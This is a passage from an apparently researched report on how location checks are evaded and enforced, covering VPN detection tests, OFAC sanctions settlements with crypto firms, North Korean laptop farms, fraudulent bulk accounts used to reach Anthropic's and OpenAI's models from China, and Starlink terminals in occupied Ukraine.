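An earlier Kingsmead test, which is public in full, shows what a figure of this kind can measure. GeoGuard approached Kingsmead Security, a consultancy, for the test, which is reported in *GeoGuard Effectiveness Testing* (2021). A tester with one laptop on a British home connection tried ten popular VPNs in three regions (the US, the UK and the rest of Europe) twice a week for four weeks, making 240 tests. GeoGuard caught the VPN in 239 of them (99.6%) and missed one UltraVPN connection to Sweden. The previous round, in 2019, had given 97.5%. Kingsmead credited the improvement to the new option that flags whole hosting companies.

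For each test, the tester turned on the VPN and opened a web page that GeoGuard hosted. This is probably why the audit and the Twente study gave such different impressions. VPN firms send only the traffic for valuable streaming services through special proxies. GeoComply itself explains that only the targeted service can then see the proxy's address, while other sites and detection vendors see the ordinary VPN server. A VPN firm has no reason to use a household address for GeoGuard's test page, so Kingsmead was testing GeoGuard on the VPNs' ordinary servers, whereas the Twente team recorded the addresses that reached Netflix.

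Kingsmead's own data support this explanation. In a separate study, which GeoComply summarises on the same page, it looked at how 59 VPN vendors reached two leading British streaming services. About half of the vendors used residential addresses, and 84% of the 171,788 addresses recorded were residential. The share of visits through these addresses may have been much lower, because vendors use each residential address briefly and each data-centre address many times.

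Suppose half of all attempts to get past a service's block came through ordinary VPN servers and half through household addresses, and GeoGuard caught 99.1% of the first group and 10% of the second. It would then catch 0.5 × 99.1% + 0.5 × 10%, or about 55%, of all attempts. The 10% is invented, since no public test gives the real rate. GeoGuard may do much better now that it looks for household addresses, and the 2025 test may have included some. The Twente study doesn't provide the real rate either, because it counted addresses rather than the share of attempts that succeeded, and it examined Netflix, which GeoComply does not name among GeoGuard's customers.

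The 2020 test used only IPv4, although UltraVPN also assigned IPv6 addresses in several countries and the Twente team later found nine times as many IPv6 addresses as IPv4 ones. The test also included no honest connections, so it could not produce a false-positive rate. Kingsmead warned that the new option might flag some homes, because their traffic can pass through the same data centres, and that services might have to make exceptions for them. The 0% false-positive rate reported in 2025 is hard to interpret without a sample size. If Kingsmead had tried 300 honest connections without a false alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as 1%, or 100,000 subscribers on a service with ten million.

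### What evasion costs

A VPN costs about as much as a streaming subscription. Lobato put typical prices in the years around the Netflix crackdown at $5 to $15 a month for a VPN and a few dollars for smart DNS. Prices have barely changed since. In March 2026, ProPrivacy, a review site that earns commission on VPN sales, listed ExpressVPN at $12.95 for one month and $6.67 a month on a long plan.

Residential proxy services usually charge by the amount of data used, which suits collecting prices from web shops better than watching films. WP Fastest Cache's *Residential Proxy vs VPN for Streaming* lists metered pricing as one reason these proxies are a poor choice for everyday viewing.

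A later Twente study, *A First Look at User-Installed Residential Proxies From a Network Operator's Perspective*, shows what the households receive. Khan, Chiapponi and colleagues signed up with eight companies that compensate people for sharing their connections and ran the software for up to seven and a half months. Seven of the companies paid a total of $53.54 for about 178 gigabytes of traffic, or roughly 30 cents a gigabyte. The eighth, BrightVPN, sent another 190 gigabytes through the connection and gave free use of its VPN instead of money. Other companies often give gift cards for streaming services, according to Streaming Media.

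At that rate, household addresses are too expensive for heavy viewing. If high-definition video takes about 3 gigabytes an hour, a person who watches two hours a night uses 180 gigabytes a month. The households that relayed it would earn $54, about four times ExpressVPN's highest monthly price, and the proxy seller's cut would be extra. A VPN firm that charges a flat fee can afford this only if most of its customers watch much less, if it saves household addresses for the streaming services that block its other addresses, or if it gets household addresses more cheaply. Free apps make cheaper addresses possible because their users supply bandwidth without being paid cash.

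## Cryptocurrency exchanges, sanctions and insiders

Cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that let people trade digital currencies such as bitcoin, can profit from evasion much as Netflix once did, because they earn money on a trade wherever the customer is. But an American exchange that serves customers in Iran breaks federal law, and the US Treasury publishes accounts of cases it settles. These accounts give far more detail than the gambling and streaming cases about what happened inside the firm that ran the check.

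### What the Treasury expects

US sanctions, enforced by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), forbid American companies to serve people in certain places. When OFAC published compliance guidance for the cryptocurrency industry in October 2021, these places included Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the Crimea region of Ukraine. The United States has since lifted its countrywide sanctions on Syria. Liability is generally strict, so OFAC can penalise a company that did not know where its customer was, although it takes the company's precautions into account.

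OFAC lets companies choose their own software but recommends that they block IP addresses from sanctioned places, compare addresses with lists of known VPN addresses, and look for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. It also wants companies to check information they collected for other reasons, such as email addresses and invoices, for clues to a customer's location. One example is a customer who gives an address in "Yalta, Krimea", which a search for "Crimea" would miss.

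These recommendations are much less demanding than American gambling regulators' rules, and they do not require customers to install inspection software. OFAC also observed that many companies adopted a sanctions policy only months or years after they opened for business. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), written with the advocacy group American Security Fund, nevertheless presents OFAC's practice as a precedent for the chip location checks that GeoComply hopes to sell.

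### Firms that had location data and did not use it

BitGo, a Palo Alto company that manages digital wallets, recorded its users' IP addresses at login for security. According to OFAC (2020), it did not use them to check whether users were in sanctioned places. Between March 2015 and December 2019, it processed 183 transactions for people whose IP addresses indicated they were in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan or Syria. Until April 2018, a name and an email address were enough to open an account. After that, BitGo also asked new customers which country they were in, but generally accepted their answers without checking them.

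The 183 transactions totalled only $9,127.79, about $50 each, so the fees can hardly explain why BitGo ignored the addresses. Ignoring them did save it the work of building a screening programme. BitGo settled for $98,830, though OFAC's release gives the sum as $93,830 in one place.

BitPay, which handles cryptocurrency payments for merchants, settled a similar case in 2021. It screened the merchants but not their customers, even though it received some customers' names, postal addresses and IP addresses. Customers in sanctioned places paid merchants about $129,000 through the service, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OFAC's First Enforcement Actions Against Digital Currency Service Providers*.

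The sums were much larger at ShapeShift, a Swiss-registered exchange run from Denver that swapped one digital currency for another from its own stock. OFAC (2025) found that between December 2016 and October 2018 it made 17,183 swaps, worth $12,570,956, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. Iran accounted for 98% of these swaps. ShapeShift conceded that IP addresses were the "only available indicator" it collected of users' locations, but it had no sanctions programme and started screening only after OFAC subpoenaed it. The swaps averaged about 26 a day, while the company handled up to 20,000 transactions a day at its peak.

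Kraken, another exchange, checked location only when a customer opened an account. The law firm Orrick (2022) reported that OFAC faulted Kraken for not applying the check to later transactions. Someone could open an account abroad, or through a VPN, and then trade from Iran without hiding their location. From October 2015 to June 2019, Kraken processed 826 transactions worth $1,680,577 for people who appeared to be in Iran, according to the Treasury announcement quoted in Digital Money Box's *Crypto Exchange Kraken Settles With Treasury Department Over Sanctions Violations*. Kraken reported the violations itself, paid $362,159 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on controls. New Jersey's gambling rules close this kind of gap by requiring further location checks after login.

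The exchange Poloniex started screening new customers about a year after it opened but did not screen its existing ones, as FindKnowDo's *Online Trading Platform Settles OFAC Charges for Sanctions Violations* describes. It processed 65,942 transactions worth $15.3 million for customers in sanctioned places, although it had their postal addresses and IP data. Blockworks' *Poloniex Settles With OFAC for $7.6M Over Sanctions Violations* put the number of customers at 232, an average of about 284 transactions each. Poloniex had more to lose by screening these customers than by screening new applicants, because they were already trading heavily. Violations fell once it introduced new controls, but some continued for another 12 months, mostly through a small number of accounts that people in Crimea had opened.

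OFAC relied heavily on the companies' own records in these cases. Most of the customers it counted had not disguised their location, or had not done so consistently, and an ordinary IP address lookup would have stopped many of them. For nearly two years, ShapeShift detected none of the people who connected from Iran, even those with Iranian IP addresses. Better location technology would not have helped ShapeShift, because it was not using the information it already had.

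### A block that failed by accident

In March 2026 OFAC settled with TradeStation Securities, a Florida stockbroker. TradeStation had two location blocks, and both stopped working for customers who used its mobile app (OFAC, 2026).

TradeStation used a firewall to block connections from IP addresses in sanctioned places, and a separate tool to check the customer's address at login. In April 2018 it introduced mobile software that ran from a server in the United States. The login tool then checked the server's address instead of the customer's, so it mistakenly let every mobile customer through, as if they were all using an American VPN. The firewall still protected the app until 21 June 2021, when an employee switched it off to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. Over the next year, people in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades worth $4,442,645.

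TradeStation had two ways of noticing such a failure, and neither worked. One was a tool it had built to simulate logins from sanctioned places, but its internet and cloud providers blocked them before they reached TradeStation's systems, so the tool could not test TradeStation's own blocks. The company stopped using it in November 2021 and did not replace it. The other was a daily list of blocked attempts that an outside service sent to the compliance staff. An employee let the subscription lapse, and for more than eight months the staff did not follow up on the missing alerts.

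TradeStation discovered the problem in June 2022, reported it and paid $1,110,661. It had earned less than $2,000 from the trades, so it had no plausible financial reason to want the block to fail. But it had been careless, because OFAC had warned it in 2021 about other faults in its location blocking.

The logs at both ShapeShift and TradeStation would have shown customers trading freely from Iranian addresses. But TradeStation wanted its block to work, and a realistic test of the app would have exposed the fault, as an outside tester exposed the flaw in Hard Rock's gambling site. ShapeShift had no block to test. Regular testing helps a company that is trying to keep people out, but does little about one that would rather not know where its customers are.

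### Staff who recommended a VPN

Staff at Exodus Movement, a software company in Omaha, knew about a partner's location block and told customers how to get round it. Exodus gives away a digital wallet. During the period OFAC investigated, users could trade on outside exchanges from within the wallet, and Exodus collected a fee for each trade.

In April 2018 one of these exchanges, which OFAC (2025) calls Exchange A, announced that it would restrict its services by location to comply with US regulations. It then began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and many users in Iran complained to Exodus that they could no longer trade. By mid-May the chief executive of Exodus had explained internally that the exchange was probably complying with US sanctions.

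On 12 occasions, support staff told a user in Iran that sanctions or US law were the reason for the block, and recommended a VPN anyway. One staff member did not expect the exchange to detect an Iranian user with a VPN, explaining that Exodus simply passed the user's current IP address to the exchange. OFAC concluded that the advice enabled users to keep trading. The rush of complaints suggests that many Iranian users had not been using a VPN consistently, if at all, and that the exchange's simple block worked on them until someone told them how to avoid it.

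The insiders in this case worked for Exodus, not for Exchange A, which ran the check. Exodus brought customers to the exchange and earned a fee when they traded. Exchange A appears to have relied on the address that Exodus forwarded, but Exodus also had emails in which the users said they were in Iran.

Only some of what the staff did was deliberate evasion. Between October 2017 and January 2019, Exodus helped users who said they were in Iran 254 times, and OFAC treated only 12 of these cases as egregious, its term for the most serious violations. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, the support team consisted mostly of independent contractors, many of them outside the United States. They routinely recommended VPNs to customers everywhere for privacy, and to Iranians also because their government restricts the internet. The company had not trained them in sanctions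 law and did not consult outside lawyers until December 2018.

Exodus settled with OFAC in December 2025 for $3,103,360 and may spend $630,000 of that on its own compliance. Exodus had not reported the violations itself, and OFAC did not explain how it learned of them. Exodus admitted nothing but promised not to contradict the agreement's account in public. The published account is therefore a negotiated one, and outsiders cannot tell what Exodus would have disputed in court.

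### Binance before and after its guilty plea

Binance, a much larger exchange, pleaded guilty to sanctions and money-laundering violations in November 2023 and paid $4.3 billion, according to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained. Representatives Casten and Meeks later wrote that it had served people in Iran, North Korea and Syria. Binance also accepted two independent monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department and the other to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, stepped down as chief executive and served four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

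Fortune (2026) reported in February that Binance's own investigators had found more than $1 billion going to Iran-linked entities through the exchange between March 2024 and August 2025, after the guilty plea. The money moved in Tether, a digital currency designed to hold a value of one dollar. According to Fortune's sources, Binance fired at least five of the investigators who had raised the findings internally, beginning in late 2025. Fortune relied on internal documents and anonymous sources.

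Binance disputes this, and told The Block that it had dismissed no investigator for raising compliance concerns (*Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran*). According to The Block's summary, the New York Times reported that Binance had disciplined at least four investigators for allegedly mishandling confidential client data. Richard Teng, the chief executive, said the company had found no sanctions violations.

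The Treasury privately demanded that Binance comply with the monitoring programme, Unchained reported. In April, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the monitorships were still working, and the two monitors did not comment publicly (Fortune, 2026). By June the Justice Department was investigating the transactions, according to *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to Bessent and Blanche on Binance* (Schiff, 2026).

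The reports remain allegations, and they concern money reaching Iran-linked entities, which may hold accounts anywhere, so a location check at login might have shown nothing unusual. The reports still matter here because the company's investigators reportedly found the payments, and the dispute is over how their managers responded. If Fortune's account is right, hiring competent investigators was not enough, because they answered to the company whose business they were investigating.

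### Penalties compared with the money involved

The official documents usually give the value of the transactions with prohibited customers, but seldom the revenue the company earned from them. The table omits Exodus because OFAC counted customer support contacts in that case, not trades.

| Company | Transactions | Value | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitGo | 183 | $9,128 | $98,830 | 1,083% |
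| Poloniex | 65,942 | $15.3 million | $7.6 million | 50% |
| TradeStation | 481 | $4.4 million | $1.1 million | 25% |
| Kraken | 826 | $1.7 million | $362,159 | 22% |
| ShapeShift | 17,183 | $12.6 million | $750,000 | 6% |

BitGo's penalty was nearly 11 times the value of its transactions. Arnold & Porter (2021), a law firm that advises companies on sanctions, called this unusual because OFAC settlements do not often exceed the value involved. The high ratio probably reflects OFAC's formula more than severity. For violations that are neither egregious nor self-reported, OFAC takes its starting figure from a fixed schedule. BitGo's was $183,000, or $1,000 for each transaction, although the average transaction was worth only $50.

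When a company reports its own non-egregious violations, OFAC instead starts from half the transaction value. For TradeStation this was $2,221,322, which OFAC halved again because of the company's fixes and other mitigating factors. For egregious violations that the company did not report, OFAC starts from the legal maximum. In the Exodus case, this was $377,700 for each of the 12 egregious contacts, compared with $1,000 for each of the other 242. The 12 contacts accounted for 95% of the starting figure, so OFAC's formula distinguishes sharply between knowing help and neglect.

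ShapeShift paid the smallest penalty relative to the money involved. OFAC's starting figure was $39.5 million, about three times the value of the swaps, and the company paid 2% of that figure. OFAC said it reduced the penalty because ShapeShift had closed in 2021 and had little money left. The settlement came almost seven years after ShapeShift's last violation, and Exodus's came after a similar gap.

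Whether neglect is profitable also depends on how likely OFAC is to act. Suppose a company earns a fraction *f* of the value of forbidden trades and, if OFAC catches it, pays a fraction *s* of that value. It profits on average if the chance of being caught is below *f* ÷ *s*. ShapeShift's margin is not public, but if it was 1%, a 6% penalty would deter a company only if it thought the chance of being caught was above about one in six. With the same margin and Poloniex's 50% penalty, a chance above one in 50 would be enough. TradeStation's revenue was so small that neglect could have been profitable only if the chance was below about one in 550.

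This calculation leaves out legal bills and reputational damage, which add to the cost of neglect, and the savings from not running a compliance department, which reduce it. It also assumes that the people who receive the profit pay the penalty, which may not be true if the company closes before the case is settled. Binance's $4.3 billion penalty would deter almost anyone, but it also covered money-laundering offences and is about 330 times the combined penalties of Exodus and the five companies in the table.

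### How representative the published cases are

Settlements cover only the companies that OFAC caught or that turned themselves in, so we can't use them to estimate what share of exchanges ignore their location data. An exchange that blocks sanctioned users properly has no reason to appear. OFAC also publishes few cases. The law firm Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* counted 11 settlements and three penalty notices in 2025 across every kind of sanctions violation, and ShapeShift and Exodus were two of the 14.

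OFAC can also close a case with a private warning called a cautionary letter. TradeStation received one in 2021 for earlier faults, and the public learned of it only because the company's blocks failed again. Published settlements therefore give only a minimum number of failures, and nobody outside OFAC can say how many more there were.

The published cases are also skewed towards customers who did not hide. OFAC and the companies counted violations mainly from IP logs, postal addresses and, at Exodus, what users wrote in their emails. An Iranian who always connected through a VPN and gave a false address would be missing from the totals in the table. A company that records nothing about its users also leaves investigators much less evidence than one that keeps good logs. OFAC probably catches careless companies more easily than cunning ones, so help of the kind Exodus gave may be more common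 than one settlement suggests.

The bias matters less for understanding how a geofence can fail. A few cases are enough to show that companies have ignored addresses already in their logs, left a broken block untested for a year and directed users around a partner's block. None of the evaders in these cases needed a sophisticated disguise.

If a company does not want its check to work, most of the people who could report it are its own employees. FinCEN offers rewards for tips about sanctions violations, but only if they lead to penalties above $1 million. BitGo, Kraken and ShapeShift all paid penalties that would have been too small to qualify.

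## Device farms, laptop farms and resold accounts

North Korean workers have held jobs at hundreds of American companies through laptop farms, where accomplices keep the computers in American homes. Because the laptops were in the permitted place, employers and investigators mostly relied on evidence other than location, such as names that did not match and the number of laptops sent to one house.

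### Device farms at a British bookmaker

Betting sites face a related problem with device farms, in which one operator runs many real or simulated devices to pose as many customers. The usual aim is to collect a welcome bonus repeatedly. In January, GeoComply (2026) announced that its software had found two farms using Dabble, a bookmaker that had recently entered the British market. GeoComply reported more than 250 "unique" devices at one house in Preston, in the north of England, and about 2,000 in central London.

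The Preston farm probably had far fewer machines than that. According to GeoComply's *How Dabble tracked 250 bonus abuse accounts to one UK house*, the operators repeatedly reset two devices so that each looked new, and Dabble saw more than 280 device identities and 255 customers. A GeoComply case study instead puts the number of devices at nearly 200, and says the operators were after £10 sign-up bonuses and £10 referral rewards. GeoComply estimated that one group of eight linked devices and users cost Dabble £1,000, or £125 each. That is hard to explain with £10 bonuses unless the accounts collected many referral rewards.

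The Preston operators were faking customers but didn't need to fake their location, because Dabble was open to people in Preston. Satellite, Wi-Fi and cell-tower signals exposed them by placing more than 250 accounts in a single house, which an IP address alone could not have done.

In London the location was probably false as well. The devices appeared to be in Berkeley Square, a small park in Mayfair. GeoComply's *The ~2,000-strong device emulator farm in London's fanciest neighbourhood* says the operators used emulators, programs that simulate a phone, to hide their true location and "teleport" to the square. GeoComply did not say where they really were. It seems to have caught them because so many simulated devices reported the same spot, a pattern that does not reveal where the operators are.

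GeoComply found both farms before Dabble turned on automatic blocking. It claimed few false positives but gave no figure. The device and location checks were voluntary, and 80 to 85% of customers agreed to them, so the results would not include a farm whose operators declined.

### How a laptop farm works

An American company that hires a remote worker often mails the worker a laptop, and some companies monitor where it connects from. David Booth, an FBI agent, described these checks in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, sworn in 2024. Companies often block IP addresses from sanctioned countries or VPNs. If a worker claims to live in the United States, they would be suspicious of a foreign IP address, and they typically ship the computer only to an American address.

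Someone living in the United States can get a foreign worker past all of these checks by receiving the employer's laptop at home, connecting it to the internet and letting the worker control it from abroad. Some of these hosts install remote-access software. Others attach a hardware switch that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse, which presumably leaves less for the employer's security software to find. Either way, the employer sees its own laptop on an ordinary household connection.

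US officials say North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers abroad to earn money for its government under other people's names. They usually work in teams in China, Russia and Southeast Asia, according to The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm*.

### The Chapman case

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest laptop farms the Justice Department has prosecuted. According to AARP's podcast episode *North Korean 'Laptop Farm' Scams Target American Companies*, she was living in a trailer without running water when somebody contacted her through LinkedIn and offered her work as the American representative of a foreign company. She later moved to a house near Phoenix, where she kept the laptops on metal shelves.

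The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023, and the workers received more than $17.1 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman pleads guilty in fraud scheme that illegally generated $17 million* (2025). The IRS investigated the case with the FBI. When prosecutors announced the charges in May 2024, they put the revenue at $6.8 million or more, less than half of what investigators eventually found.

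Chapman helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a carmaker, an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the scheme used 68 stolen identities and that investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. She had labelled each laptop with the employer and identity it was used for. She had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. It is unclear how the workers hid the location of those machines, but they would have needed a VPN or some other relay if an employer was checking IP addresses.

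Many of the jobs came through staffing firms, which may have made the fraud easier because the company that used the worker was often not the one that had checked the worker's documents. The workers also tried to get into two government agencies, mostly without success.

### What hosts earn and what they risk

Prosecutors put Chapman's earnings at $176,850 (Fortune, 2025), which is roughly $59,000 a year and about 1% of what the workers received. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison, ordered her to pay back the $176,850, and took $284,556 that she was due to pass on to the North Koreans. She had written in an email that she could go to federal prison for the work. The FBI agent Joe Hooper told AARP that Chapman suspected the workers were in China but did not realise they were North Korean.

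Hosts in another group received a larger share. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that placed workers at more than 100 companies from about 2021 to October 2024 and brought in more than $5 million. Six people in the United States earned nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the revenue. Most went to Kejia Wang, who managed the American side, and Zhenxing Wang, who hosted laptops and helped set up shell companies to collect the pay. A judge ordered the two to forfeit $600,000 they had received, so the other four earned less than $100,000 in total. Kejia Wang received 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang received 92.

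Besides the wages, the employers lost at least $3 million to legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One overseas participant also got into a California defence contractor's files and took export-controlled military data.

A host costs North Korea little and is easy to replace. Prosecutors can also reach the host much more easily than the workers. Eight other people indicted in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, when the department announced the two Wangs' sentences. The long sentences may deter Americans who understand what they are joining, but will have less effect on someone who believes, at least at first, that the job is legitimate.

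### Renting an identity

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold the arrangement as a service. His website, UpWorkSell, rented out accounts on freelance job sites and payment services. According to Booth's affidavit, he charged one customer $80 a month for a freelance account, $250 for a payment account in a stolen name and $200 a month to host a laptop. A laptop in California cost $400. He had a technical manager to help customers whose laptops went offline and a finance manager who collected the rent.

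When Didenko pleaded guilty, the Justice Department said he had managed as many as 871 identities and at least three American laptop farms. The farms held about 79 computers at one point. The person who hosted laptops for him in Virginia received only $2,030.53 from one of his payment accounts between February and December 2023, mostly in payments of $100.

Some of the identities were stolen, but other people seem to have rented theirs out. Didenko's files included photographs of people holding an identity document next to a handwritten sign with the date, which job sites ask for when they verify a new user. Some of these people also did video interviews for his customers. Someone can truthfully pass an identity check and then hand the account to somebody else, just as a laptop can pass a location check while somebody else operates it remotely.

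The groups also worked together. One of Didenko's customers asked him to send a laptop from one of his farms to Chapman's, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). Workers may therefore keep their jobs after a farm closes if they can get the laptop out in time or persuade the employer to send another.

### What gave the workers away

The FBI learned of Chapman's farm because one employer reviewed its hiring. Hooper said the company noticed discrepancies in a worker's addresses, then found several LinkedIn profiles for the worker, one of which looked superficial. The FBI found from shipping records that the worker's laptop had gone to an address the worker had not given as their own, and that many other computers had gone there too. Chapman had also posted a TikTok video with her shelves of laptops visible.

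The same pattern exposed the Preston bookmaker accounts, but here no single employer could have seen it. Each had sent one laptop, or a few, to an American house, and only someone with the shipping records of many companies could tell that the house had received dozens. Once the FBI told employers about one false worker, some found others on their own. More companies came forward after Chapman's indictment made the news, and so did people who realised they might be hosts themselves.

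Booth's affidavit shows how uneven the employers' identity checks were. In early 2024, applicants used one Pennsylvanian's stolen identity to apply to several companies. One company recognised the documents as false. Another held three video interviews, paid for a background check, which the applicant passed, and sent a laptop and a relocation bonus. It dismissed the applicant only after the Pennsylvanian got in touch, having learned of the theft partly because a company they had never worked for mailed a laptop to their home.

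At least five companies submitted this identity to E-Verify, the government's service for confirming that someone may work in the United States. E-Verify requires a document with a photograph but cannot compare a driving licence photo with the state's records, so a forger can combine a real person's details with a different face. Requests to appear in person are harder to satisfy. When Booth interviewed the staffing firm, a worker who needed to give fingerprints for a government contract was on "disability leave". Booth said such workers often report an illness or other calamity when an employer wants to meet them.

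Amazon caught one remote worker by measuring keystroke delay. A staffing agency had hired the worker, a systems administrator who claimed to be in Arizona, and Amazon had sent a laptop there. Keystrokes from a worker in the US should have reached Amazon's servers within a few dozen milliseconds, but these took about 110, as heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* reported, citing a Bloomberg interview with Amazon's security chief. The laptop was in Arizona, but the distance to the person controlling it added the delay, and investigators traced the traffic to China, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*.

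If a normal keystroke took 30 milliseconds, a signal in optical fibre could travel about 16,000 kilometres in the remaining 80. That fits someone controlling the laptop from Asia, but slow software or a poor connection could add as much delay, so the delay was only a reason to look closer. Amazon watched the worker for several days and examined the job application before acting. Unlike most operators of geofences, Amazon owned the laptop and had installed its own security software on it.

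### How many farms go unnoticed

The money involved gives a rough idea of how long the workers kept their jobs. The last case in the table comes from an autumn 2026 indictment, so its figures are allegations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

| Case | American companies | Workers' revenue | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 309 | $17.1 million | about $55,000 |
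| Wang and Wang | over 100 | over $5 million | about $50,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | about 70 | over $3 million | about $43,000 |

The Record described the jobs in Chapman's case as paying six figures. At $100,000 a year, $55,000 is between six and seven months' pay, which suggests that a typical employer paid for months of work before the arrangement ended. This is not the average time to detection, because some workers kept a job for years, others lost it almost at once, and many jobs must have ended for ordinary reasons.

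Nobody has published an estimate of how many laptop farms exist, so there is no way to calculate a detection rate. The United Nations estimates that the workers earn North Korea up to $600 million a year. Chapman's farm brought in about $5.7 million a year, or 1% of that. The comparison is loose because the UN figure is an upper estimate and may include money earned without American laptop farms. Even so, if one of the largest farms prosecuted accounted for about 1% of the business, investigators have probably found only a small part of it.

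Amazon's security chief said that job applications from North Koreans rose 27% from quarter to quarter in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), though better detection at Amazon could account for some of the rise.

In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home. Searches in the Wang case in October 2024 had recovered more than 70 devices from eight places, about nine each, and Chapman alone had more than 90. Three sets of raids are too few to show that laptop farms are getting smaller, but a host with four laptops would stand out much less in shipping records than one with 90. Researchers expected the disruption from the Texas raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

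### AI services closed to users in China

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their AI models in China, so users there need accounts that appear to belong to people elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

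Much of this access came through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and pass customers' requests through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with unrelated customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller could replace it.

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed, so the volume on a single account would have revealed little. Anthropic linked the accounts, as investigators could link the laptops in Chapman's house, by what they had in common, which included payment methods, synchronised timing, IP addresses and other data attached to the requests. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attribution without its logs, and Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on AI chips.

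OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee that month. It said people linked to DeepSeek had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and hide where they come from.

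## Starlink terminals in places where they are barred

Starlink terminals, the dishes that connect customers to SpaceX's satellite internet service, are probably the closest parallel to smuggled AI chips among commercial products. Resellers sell them in many countries, and smugglers carry them into places where SpaceX does not offer the service. SpaceX could locate the terminals, yet Russian forces in Ukraine used them for about two years before the company cut most of them off in February 2026.

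### What SpaceX can see

A terminal works only while it exchanges radio signals with satellites overhead. Each satellite aims narrow beams at patches of ground, so the network needs a terminal's rough location to serve it. An owner might feed the terminal's navigation receiver a false position, but if that position were hundreds of kilometres off, the terminal would probably lose its connection because the beam would point at the wrong place. An error of a few kilometres is more plausible, and near a front line it can be enough to make a terminal in a barred area appear to be in a permitted one.

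Outsiders know much less than Starlink about where a terminal is. A website receives only the user's IP address, and Starlink traffic joins the public internet at about 65 known points, which may be thousands of kilometres from the user. *StarLoc* (2026) proposes that Starlink include each terminal's approximate location in its IP address, made coarse enough to cover a minimum number of terminals. Starlink could do this only because it already has the location.

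SpaceX can also disable individual terminals by their ID numbers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*. But a terminal's location doesn't reveal who has it, and a company that knows both must still choose to disable the terminal.

### Two years of Russian use

The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. By autumn 2025, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026), the country had around 200,000, only half of which had come through official channels.

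SpaceX never sold Starlink in Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Russian forces got terminals that intermediaries had imported through third countries and registered to front men. TechSpot's *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* reports that thousands were smuggled through Central Asia's black market. Russian troops used them for internet access at the front and to relay video from drones. This use had begun by the end of 2023, according to Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026).

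When reports of Russian use emerged, SpaceX replied that it did no business with the Russian military and that Starlink did not work in Russia. Both statements could be true while Russian soldiers were using terminals in occupied Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Not a problem, a catastrophe* reports that the service stayed on in a sizeable part of the occupied territory, partly at Ukraine's request.

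Ukraine's own forces used Starlink around the front, so blocking an area would have cut them off too. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then digital transformation minister, said that switching Starlink off in frontline areas would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drone operations. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher, suggested in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Russia reportedly using Starlink in Ukraine* that SpaceX might also fear drawing the front line in the wrong place and leaving Ukrainians without coverage.

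Blocking every terminal with doubtful paperwork would not have worked either. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) noted that Ukrainian forces had many more unverified terminals than the Russians did. In SpaceX's records, a terminal a volunteer bought abroad for a Ukrainian unit could look much the same as one a smuggler bought for a Russian unit. SpaceX knew where the terminals were, and Ukraine knew, or could find out, which ones belonged to its own people, but nobody combined this information until 2026.

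In December 2025 Russian forces began using Starlink to guide drones at scale, and some could strike targets up to 80 kilometres behind the lines. On 26 January 2026 a Starlink-controlled drone circled over Kyiv for several hours. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said such drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and were steered by an operator in real time.

### The list of approved terminals

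Ukraine and SpaceX responded with speed limits, which make a terminal of little use on a fast drone, and a list of approved terminals. Ukraine compiles the list, and since 2 February SpaceX has blocked any terminal anywhere in Ukraine whose identifiers are not on it.

Soldiers submitted their terminals through DELTA, a secure military system. Businesses were to use a government website, and civilians had to go to an administrative service centre in person. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How to complete Starlink verification* said civilians could not register online "for security reasons". It warned of early-morning queues, power cuts at the centres and waits of up to 48 hours. It offered no way to check whether a terminal was on the list.

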